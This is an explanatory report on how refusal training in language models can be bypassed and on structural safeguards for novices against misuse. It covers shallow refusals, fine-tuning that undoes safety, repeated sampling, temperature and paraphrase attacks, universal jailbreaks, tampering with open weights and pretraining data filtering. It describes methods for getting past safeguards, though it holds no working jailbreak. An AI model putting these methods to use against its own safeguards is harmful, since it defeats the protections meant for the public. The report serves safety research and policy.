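# Safeguards against misuse of language models by non-experts, beyond refusal training

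## Refusal training and the other places a barrier can stand

Large language models learn to answer questions, write code and explain procedures from vast amounts of public text, some of which would help a person do harm. Developers worry most that a model will help someone without training attempt what used to take an expert, such as work with a dangerous pathogen or a serious cyberattack. Their usual defence is refusal training, which makes a model likely to decline harmful requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Structural safeguards are barriers that do not depend on the model declining. They act on what the model learns, on its internal components, on the text that passes in and out of it, or on who may use it. Testing whether these safeguards reduce what an untrained person can achieve is harder than testing whether a model refuses.

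### How a model learns to refuse

Suppose, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, that a developer wanted nobody but professional bakers to learn how to make sourdough bread.

The problem starts in pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of making a model. A neural network is trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. No one specifies which facts the network should learn, but it gets better at predicting the next word of a baking manual partly by learning about baking. The result is a base model, which will continue a sourdough recipe as readily as a sonnet.

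Post-training is shorter than pre-training and shapes the model's behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the common methods in its 2025 report on mitigations. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a small set of sample answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In a newer variant, another AI system compares the answers using written principles.

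All of this changes probabilities. At every step a model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. If x is the request and h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the tokens of a forbidden answer h, then the chance of getting that answer is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ | x, h₁) × p(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

Refusal training drives the product towards zero, which it can do by shrinking one factor and leaving the others as they were after pretraining. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly argues, by extension from studies of reasoning, that safety training in general makes harmful output less likely but leaves the capability in place. The probability of harmful output is also rarely zero, so someone who asks many times may still get it.

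*Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for policymakers from the time of GPT-4, reports that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and cut the model's rule-breaking responses by 82 per cent. But users found a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards, within 24 hours of the model's release.

### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at which of the product's factors refusal training reduces. They gave 330 harmful instructions to small models from the Llama 2 and Gemma families. The safety-trained Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and the safety-trained Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent. Then they took the base models, which had no safety training, and started each answer with a stock refusal phrase. Harmful answers from the Llama base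 model fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the phrase, and from the Gemma base model from 85.4 per cent to between 1 and 14 per cent. Pretraining had already taught both models how to continue a refusal once it has begun.

Safety-trained models seem to take a shortcut by changing mainly how they begin their answers. Qi and colleagues measured, token by token, how far each model departed from its base model on harmful answers, and found a wide gap over the first few tokens and a narrow one afterwards. They attribute this to the training material. People who write sample answers do not write ones that turn into a refusal halfway through, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful openings that reinforcement learning could penalise.

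*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why training on the later words of a refusal changes a model very little. Training changes a model most where its predictions are uncertain. If the base model already gives the next word of a refusal a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal at that position is at most a constant times √(2ε), which approaches zero as the model becomes more certain. The proof assumes near-certainty, but in two Llama models the measured probabilities levelled off at around one half, so the argument describes a tendency.

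Shallow training is easy to undo. In a test by Qi and colleagues, six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

Training can also make refusals deeper. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. The success rate of one family of attacks fell from between 42 and 57 per cent to below 5 per cent, that of a second from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent, and that of a third only from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. The model's score for general usefulness barely moved. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a paper of May 2026, reports that training in stages of rising difficulty suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as the standard method, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and the 100th token. The depth of a refusal therefore depends on how the model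 is trained. But standard practice seems not to have caught up, since *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current models, and even deeper refusal training leaves the model's knowledge intact.

### A thin wrapper

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested how intact a skill remains after fine-tuning, using models small enough to inspect closely. One model learned in pretraining to count how often the letter a occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, on strings that always held exactly one more b than a. An easy solution is to keep counting a and add one, and the model did roughly that. It kept the old skill and added a small correction, which the researchers call a wrapper. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the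 old skill. Retraining also restored it, in 100 to 3,000 steps depending on the set-up, compared with 4,500 for a model whose pretraining had centred on counting b.

They repeated the exercise with models that write children's stories. These models learned to write plot twists in pretraining and were then fine-tuned not to, which is closer to refusal training. The fairest comparison is between a fine-tuned model that put twists in 12 per cent of its stories and a control that had never seen a twist in pretraining but used them at the same rate. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model had reached 56 per cent and the control 31 per cent. After 300 steps, the figures were 69 and 44 per cent, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories, so the direction of the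 gap is more reliable than its size.

This does not prove that safety training is always superficial. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the evidence from larger models is compatible with that idea in selected models and settings, but that it does not show that post-training changes only style. Post-training can also hide good behaviour. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that training four models to reason at length masked their safety mechanisms without removing them.

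The effect of fine-tuning on safety is also hard to measure. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, note that even harmless fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but their safety scores also changed a surprising amount with trivial changes to the set-up. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same institute, found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety tests with gibberish, which automated judges grade unreliably. Results also vary between models. Qi and colleagues found that harmless training on summarising conversations raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent in Llama and hardly at all in Gemma.

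### Whom the barrier has to stop

Bypassing a model's refusal matters only to the extent that it gives someone uplift. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as the internet. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who can find and follow the textbook.

This report focuses on novices, people with little or no training in the field and modest means. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as an individual with "little to no experience" in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts an attempt at misuse only if it takes more than two weeks. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting.) The definition excludes a doctoral student in virology or a funded group.

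A barrier that only delays an expert can stop a novice. In the risk model of Clymer and colleagues, success takes time, and people differ in how much time they will spend. An expert who runs into a safeguard can rely on the literature or memory instead. Novices turn to the language model because they lack those alternatives, and each hour they spend getting past a safeguard leaves less time they are willing to spend on the real work. They are also poorly equipped to notice when an answer obtained this way is incomplete or wrong.

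This reasoning fails if someone else does the work of getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as an automatic or trivially easy method for turning any question into one the model answers as if it had no safeguards. A skilled person may need weeks to find one, but a novice can then copy it. Their hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing the safeguards after release and buys up jailbreaks on the black market once a novice could afford them.

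### From the corpus to the user

The sourdough recipe passes several points on its way to a home baker, and a barrier can stand at each of them.

A model's knowledge of how to make sourdough begins as a few thousand web pages in the training corpus. A developer can filter these out before pretraining so that the model never learns the method. The filter has to catch nearly all of them, and it will probably remove some pages on beer and cheese as well. If the pages stay in, the developer can try to remove the knowledge from the model's weights by further training, which is called unlearning. Or the developer can arrange pretraining so that knowledge about sourdough collects in one separable part of the network, then switch that part on for professional bakers and off for everyone else.

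Next, the service can check who users are before it lets them in, and limit its baking features to people who show that they run a bakery. A classifier (here, a model that labels text as allowed or forbidden) can then screen each request and block it before it reaches the model. Refusal training matters only if the request gets through. If the model still answers, a classifier can check the answer before the user sees it.

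Decomposition is the splitting of a forbidden project into harmless-looking requests. If baking sourdough were forbidden, for example, a user could ask separately about wild yeast, wet dough and steam in ovens without ever mentioning sourdough. A check that reads one exchange at a time would pass all three questions. To counter this, the service needs a record of what each account has asked for and a way to warn or ban the account's owner.

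### Two ways of sorting the barriers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts mitigations into five groups. Four of them cover most of this route. The fifth, "supporting ecosystem" measures such as better screening of DNA orders, lies outside the model and its service. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses three layers instead.

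| Where the barrier stands | Frontier Model Forum group | Siddiqui and colleagues' layer | With public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Capability limitation | Data | Holds until someone supplies the knowledge again |
| Weights, after training | Capability limitation | Learning | Holds as far as it resists further training |
| Switchable parts | No group of its own | No layer of its own | Holds only if the developer deletes the part first |
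| Refusal training | Behavioural alignment | Learning | Cheap to undo |
| Checks on requests and answers | Detection and intervention | System | Gone |
| Account history | Detection and intervention | No layer of its own | Gone |
| Access | Access control | No layer of its own | Gone |

Siddiqui and colleagues base the three layers on a distinction between alignment and capability control. Alignment, they argue, means following human intentions and values, which depend on context. A response that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere, so a user can exploit alignment by inventing a suitable context. Capability control aims to set limits that hold in every context, including under deliberate attack. The paper also distinguishes suppressing a capability, as refusal training and classifiers do, from removing it. Filtering and unlearning are meant to remove capabilities, although the paper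 cites evidence that unlearned knowledge can leave traces and come back.

To the objection that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate limits, they reply that attackers manipulate the context such a model would rely on. To the objection that knowledge in a large model is too entangled to cut out, they concede that removal will be imperfect and that a model may rebuild what it lost from facts that remain. They maintain that making misuse harder is still worthwhile because most realistic attackers have few resources. This argument about novices is more persuasive than the one for absolute prohibition. A limit that holds in every context would also restrict vaccine researchers, who, under the Forum's report, could get a less restricted model after an identity check. Someone has to decide who gets knowledge that has honest uses, and the three layers don't provide for that decision.

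### When the weights are public

Everything in the lower part of the table assumes a closed-weight model, which people can reach only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run or alter them on their own machines. The developer then has no login page, sees no requests and keeps no history. Whoever runs the model decides whether to run a classifier beside it. Clifford notes that disabling such filters often means changing a few lines of code, and he cites a study in which researchers reversed the safety fine-tuning of several Llama models for under $200.

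Once a model's weights are public, the only safeguards left are those the developer built in before release. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence in this setting. The test of any such safeguard is tamper resistance, meaning how much fine-tuning or other alteration it survives. Novices seldom do the tampering themselves, because one capable person can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and post the altered copy for everyone else to download. The safeguards therefore have to withstand the most skilled person who cares to attack them, even if they are meant to stop only beginners.

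## How random sampling lets a refusal fail

Refusal training makes a harmful answer unlikely. The protection this gives depends on how the software picks each word and how often someone asks.

### Drawing an answer

The probabilities from which the software draws each token start out as scores, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts them. If zᵢ is the score of token i, then

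pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the model nearly always picks the top token. A high temperature narrows them, so the model picks other tokens more often.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for sourdough recipes, and its answers can begin only with "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which leads to the recipe. Training has raised the score of "Sorry" to 6.9 points above that of "Sure". The same model then begins with "Sure" in about one in a million answers at a temperature of 0.5, about one in 1,000 at 1, and about three in 100 at 2.

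An exponential is never zero, so no finite gap between the scores makes "Sure" impossible. Each further tenfold reduction in its probability requires widening the gap by another 2.3 points. This gets harder as training continues, because the training signal weakens as the model becomes more certain of its refusal.

The software can also remove the less likely tokens before it picks one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. All other tokens get a probability of zero. With top-p set to 0.9, "Sure" could never be the first word of an answer in the sourdough example.

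But truncation works on one token at a time, without considering where that token leads. A forbidden answer can get through if each of its tokens makes the shortlist at its own step, and its opening may look harmless. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) includes two answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the same forbidden request, one beginning "I can't provide" and the other "I can provide". Once an answer has begun the second way, shallow refusal training does little to stop it.

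Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, so the same request gets the same answer unless small variations in the hardware's arithmetic change it. A reworded request, however, produces new scores and can get a different answer, so a greedy system is safe only if no wording that people try produces a harmful one. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 forbidden requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the refusal. The paraphrases often shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent under the worst paraphrase.

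### Asking again

Let p be the probability that a single try produces a harmful answer. The model withstands one try with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, as they roughly are when each one starts a new conversation, it withstands n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent try has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past the refusal, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5 per cent after 100 tries, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 3,000.

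The same arithmetic applies to all users together. If people send a model a million dangerous requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average. That matters to the developer, but it does little to help any particular novice, whose own chance of success depends on how many times they are willing to try.

### When some requests are harder than others

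Using a single value of p for every request is a simplification. Suppose half of all forbidden requests never succeed and the other half succeed 0.2 per cent of the time. The average is still 0.1 per cent, so a test with one try per request couldn't distinguish this case from the previous one. But after 1,000 tries each, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent with a single p, and it can never exceed 50 per cent. The share is lower because many of the extra tries go to requests that will never produce a harmful answer or already have.

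Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat the general case. They assume that p varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 whose height at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The share of requests still unbroken after n tries is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over this curve. Multiplying the curve by (1 − p)ⁿ simply replaces β with β + n, so the average is a ratio of two known constants:

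Γ(α + β) Γ(β + n) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + n)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large n the ratio is close to C × n^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β), so the unbroken share falls as a power of n. If α is 0.4, about 40 per cent of the unbroken requests stay unbroken after each tenfold increase in tries. If every request instead had the same p of 0.1 per cent, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tries would cut the unbroken share from 37 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. A small α means that many requests have p near 0, and these stay unbroken even after many tries.

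The formula can forecast the results of a long series of tries from a short one. The predicted share of requests still refused after N tries is the share still refused after a smaller number n, multiplied by (n/N)^α. Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of forbidden requests, using automated attacks on two models. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, which puts each request's observed success rate per try into 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, had a mean error of 12.04 points. It predicts that a request refused in all 100 tries will never succeed. In one case it predicted a success rate of 77 per cent and the beta formula predicted 89 per cent, while the true rate was 93 per cent.

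The value of α is specific to the set of requests, model, attack and judge used to estimate it, and the forecast no longer holds if any of them changes. The beta distribution also excludes requests with a p of exactly zero, which implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is repeated enough. A thousand tries can't test this, because a request that succeeds once in ten million tries would almost certainly give the same results as one that never succeeds.

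### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a tester asks a model for something forbidden n times and gets n refusals. The true p could still be above zero. The usual way to limit it is to find the largest p at which such a clean record would still have a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a model refuses 1,000 times in a row, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 0.3 per cent. But if p were 0.3 per cent, a user who tried another 1,000 times would still have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that p is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million refusals in a row.

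Safety benchmarks typically collect one to three answers per request, as Broadwater (2026) notes in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. If a model refuses a request three times out of three, p for that request could still be as high as 63 per cent. Pooling many requests gives a better estimate of the average p, and one refusal to each of 300 different requests puts it below 1 per cent. But someone who wants a harmful answer can choose the request and the wording, and the average p is a poor guide to p for the request most likely to succeed.

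### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how well repetition alone gets past refusals. They used 313 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, another standard collection, without changing the wording. Five small open-weight models, all trained to refuse, answered each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. Another model, trained to grade such answers, judged which ones were harmful.

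| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With repeated sampling, the number of requests that produced something harmful rose sixfold for the weakest model and from one to 56 for the strongest. Two models that tied when each request was sampled once ended up ten points apart.

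Errors by the judge could inflate these numbers. With 10,000 answers to each request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to 63 per cent of requests even if the model were perfectly safe. The results for Olmo suggest a much lower error rate, since the judge flagged none of the 10,000 answers for 82 per cent of the requests. If false alarms were equally likely for every model and request, they could occur at most about once in 50,000 answers, which is too rare to explain the figures for the two Llama models. But the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others', and the lowest figures in the table are the least certain.

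The experiment took more than three million answers per model. To get by with fewer, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established statistical technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, and then correct for the alteration. If the copy writes a certain harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 100 and the original with a probability of 1 in 100,000, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. For k answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

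p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, P is the probability under the original model and Q the probability under the copy. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can write everything the original can. It is also precise if the two models are similar. If they differ too much, a handful of answers with enormous weights decide the result.

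This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers it could estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain answers would include no failures 95 times out of 100. Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30 per cent of their paraphrased requests to predict how bad the worst of the rest would be, and the predictions were close. But they couldn't check the smallest estimates against plain sampling, because 10,000 plain answers are too few to confirm a probability of one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own closed-weight model but an outside examiner usually can't.

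### What temperature does in practice

Tests on real models do not consistently show the pattern in the sourdough example, where a higher temperature makes the refusal fail more often. Broadwater first tested one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, and found failures in 5.5 per cent of answers at a temperature of 0, 6.8 per cent at 0.7 and 7.6 per cent at 1. He then gave about 90 requests to four models, between 20 and 100 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. As the temperature rose, the failure rate stayed roughly level for three of the models and fell from about 8 per cent to about 3 per cent for the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B.

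Part of the explanation is that Broadwater counted every answer that was not both safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish. At a temperature of 0, GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish in 6.1 per cent of its answers and failed in other ways in only 1.7 per cent. Most of its five-point improvement must therefore have come from producing less gibberish. The definition also changes how models compare. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B under this broad definition, but 4.25 times as often if only harmful answers counted.

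Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found that drawing more answers from Qwen2.5-7B, raising the temperature and loosening top-p each steadily increased the share of requests with an unsafe answer. This is probably compatible with Broadwater's result. A higher temperature makes the less likely kind of answer more common, so the model gives more harmful answers to requests it usually refuses and more refusals to requests it usually grants. Broadwater averaged over all answers, so the two effects can cancel out. Hajra and colleagues counted a request as broken if any one of up to 64 answers was unsafe, which becomes more likely as the answers vary more. Their measure applies to anyone who can ask repeatedly and keep the best result.

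A developer can lower the temperature on its own service, which should make refusals more consistent for requests that the model nearly always refuses, but users who run an open-weight model set the temperature themselves.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

All of these counts depend on a person or program judging whether an answer is harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined how much that judgment matters. They sent Llama 2-7B each of 50 forbidden requests 100 times, in the original wording, at a temperature of 0.8 with both kinds of truncation on. On a single try, none of the requests had succeeded by any measure.

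After 100 tries, the success rate was 100 per cent by a check that only looked for stock phrases of refusal, 80 per cent by a trained classifier, and 50 per cent by a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read the answers, they put the rate at about 42 per cent. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. In another part of the study, a family of attacks scored 96.0 per cent by the phrase check and 2.7 per cent by the strict grader. Of 50 sampled answers from those attacks, 31 merely repeated the request in English.

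The figure of 42 per cent is uncertain because it comes from one author's informal reading, by their own standards, of an old, small model's answers to 50 requests. It does agree fairly well with the strict grader, though. Repeating the requests got real harmful content out of a model that had refused all of them the first time, even with truncation. Counting every answer without a refusal would have overstated the effect by a factor of more than two. The manual check established only that an answer looked useful, since no one tried to follow it.

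### Can any behaviour be prompted out?

Repetition relies on luck. In 2023, researchers at the Hebrew University and the company AI21 Labs published a theorem according to which the right prompt makes luck unnecessary. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component:

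P = w × P₋ + (1 − w) × P₊

Here w is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone has typed anything, and refusal training can make it tiny. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem rests on two conditions. The ill-behaved component must have an average score of at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. It must also be distinguishable from the other component: each further sentence that it writes must, on average, be more probable under it than under the well-behaved one, by at least d on a logarithmic scale. Then for any small ε there is a prompt of

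(1/d) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε.

The reasoning resembles inferring who wrote a text from its contents, because a model continues text in the manner that the text suggests. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^d. The odds start near w, so they become even after roughly ln(1/w) / d sentences, and a few more sentences make the well-behaved component negligible. Because the number of sentences grows only logarithmically with 1/w, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the necessary prompt by only 6.9/d sentences.

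Wolf and colleagues extend the result to several common defences. Greedy decoding and truncation don't help, because the whole distribution shifts towards the ill-behaved component and bad answers become the most probable. Generating n answers and showing only the best-behaved one adds ln(n)/d sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. A standing instruction to behave well helps more, since the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the instruction's length. Refusals earlier in the same conversation also help more, since they become part of the text the model continues.

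The theorem assumes that a model's distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, and that the worse part stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest however long the text gets. The first assumption is weak, since one can split any distribution this way, but the second is strong. People often leave it out and summarise the theorem as saying that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be prompted out, which overstates the result. The softmax gives every answer a non-zero probability, but this doesn't guarantee that a persistently bad part exists. A model that gives away a sourdough recipe once in 1,000 draws need not contain a component that always would, because the slip may be a stray token, after which the model returns to refusing.

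The experiments also can't settle whether real models meet the condition. No one knows how to extract such components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. For a trait called agreeableness, they estimated d at about 20, and the safety-trained model switched to the bad behaviour after roughly three sentences, much as the theory predicts. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but the traits they tested, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, are attitudes, which a model can adopt without knowing anything difficult. A prompt may make a model willing to explain a difficult task without making its explanation correct.

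The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a user will find a suitable prompt, only that one exists, and Wolf and colleagues concede that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail. It applies to a model on its own, without a separate program that inspects and rejects prompts. Despite these limits, the logarithm means that where the assumptions hold even approximately, training a model to refuse more reliably makes it only slightly harder to manipulate with a prompt. In the experiments, d was about five times as large after safety training as before, and Wolf and colleagues conjecture from this that training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

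### One answer is rarely enough

Both the formula for repeated tries and the theorem count a single harmful answer as a failure. A novice with a dangerous project needs many correct answers. If 20 steps depend on the model and each answer is right 90 per cent of the time, all 20 are right in only 12 per cent of cases. If each answer is right 95 per cent of the time, that rises to 36 per cent.

A non-expert can recognise a refusal more easily than an error, and can respond by asking again. If the model complies with probability p = 0.1 per cent on each try, getting answers for 20 steps would take about 20,000 tries on average. That is impractical by hand, but a script could do it easily, at least with an open-weight model.

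A wrong answer is harder to spot than a refusal because it looks much like a right one. Suppose each try gets past the refusal with probability p, and a fraction c of the resulting answers are correct. An expert can keep asking until they recognise a correct answer, so their chance of success after n tries is 1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. A novice who can't tell the difference has to accept some answer, and it is correct with probability c, however many tries came before. Extra tries therefore help experts, who need the model less, more than they help novices.

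Novices can narrow this gap. They can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, which works if the model's mistakes vary but not if it makes the same mistake every time. They can also check the answers against a textbook, if they understand it. Measuring how well this works in practice requires trials with real novices. In some projects, the result itself shows whether something went wrong. A baker can see that a loaf hasn't risen, but can't tell from that which of the 20 answers was wrong.

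## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model's training data contains nothing about sourdough, a user who bypasses its refusal to discuss the subject gets only guesses, even after asking repeatedly.

To keep a topic out of the training data, a developer has to find the documents about it. A pretraining corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the developer uses a program called a filter to select which ones to delete.

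### Sorting 400 million documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) built such a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. Each model was first trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, about 410 million documents. A shorter final stage, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific papers and worked questions.

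The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To compile it, the researchers had a language model extract specialised vocabulary from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had marked as bordering on dangerous. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. This plain text search takes almost no compute and clears 91.6 per cent of the web documents. The remaining 8.4 per cent can go on to a small classifier, which estimates the probability that each document contains the unwanted knowledge.

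The strong filter deletes everything the blocklist catches without using the classifier, which removes 8.4 per cent of the web documents and 9.4 per cent of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same for the web documents, but it uses the classifier to review the annealing documents, which contain much of the useful science, and deletes only 5.0 per cent of them. Its threshold is still cautious, since it deletes a document if the classifier puts the probability of unwanted content above roughly 1 per cent.

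Using the classifier in both stages required the most extra computation, equal to 0.83 per cent of the amount needed for training. About 70 per cent of that extra computation went into preparing and training the filter, which a developer needs to do only once, so the overhead should be a smaller percentage for larger models.

The blocklist caught 98 per cent of the unwanted documents in a labelled test set, but its terms include "memory b cells" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in plenty of ordinary medical writing. In another version of the filter, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier to delete only documents it rated more likely than not to be on the topic, which removed 0.94 per cent of the web documents. If the classifier's ratings were correct, about eight in nine of the web documents that the strong filter deleted were false positives, meaning harmless documents that a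 safeguard blocks.

### A test that models could pass by guessing

The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, to test what the models had learned. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that is close to biological weapons work but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25 per cent.

Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent. Three larger language models that were given the options without the question scored between 50 and 55 per cent. A good score could therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests as much as knowledge of biology.

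O'Brien and colleagues made two cleaner versions. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. The second shows the model only the question, so that it cannot compare the options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, correct for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. This method works for 1,076 of the questions.

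| Model | WMDP-Bio without guessable questions | WMDP-Bio with options hidden | MMLU, a broad exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Pure guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, their lead over guessing was half the unfiltered model's or slightly more, perhaps because some shortcuts remained after the cleaning. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 extra multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

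The filters did little harm to other abilities. The average score across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose by nearly two points with the weak one.

These results have two weaknesses. First, the unfiltered model knew little, because the researchers stopped training once it reached 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio, only four points above the longest-option rule. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a small model from learning a little, but not that it can keep a capable model from learning enough to be dangerous. Second, the filter had an unusual advantage, because its blocklist came from the same collection of papers that the question writers had used. A developer without such a collection would probably miss more.

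### Teaching the knowledge back

In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, six steps of fine-tuning undid refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the papers the filter was designed to exclude. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after pretraining.

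These tests mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a later training step that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning tends to put a thin wrapper over an existing skill. Training on almost anything may disturb that wrapper and expose the knowledge under it, but a filtered model has no such knowledge to expose.

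Without any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did better on multiple-choice questions and against prompts that contained 16 worked examples. Filtering did better when the answer options were hidden and, on average, against an automated search for prompts that get past safeguards. Models with both defences did best across the whole range of attacks.

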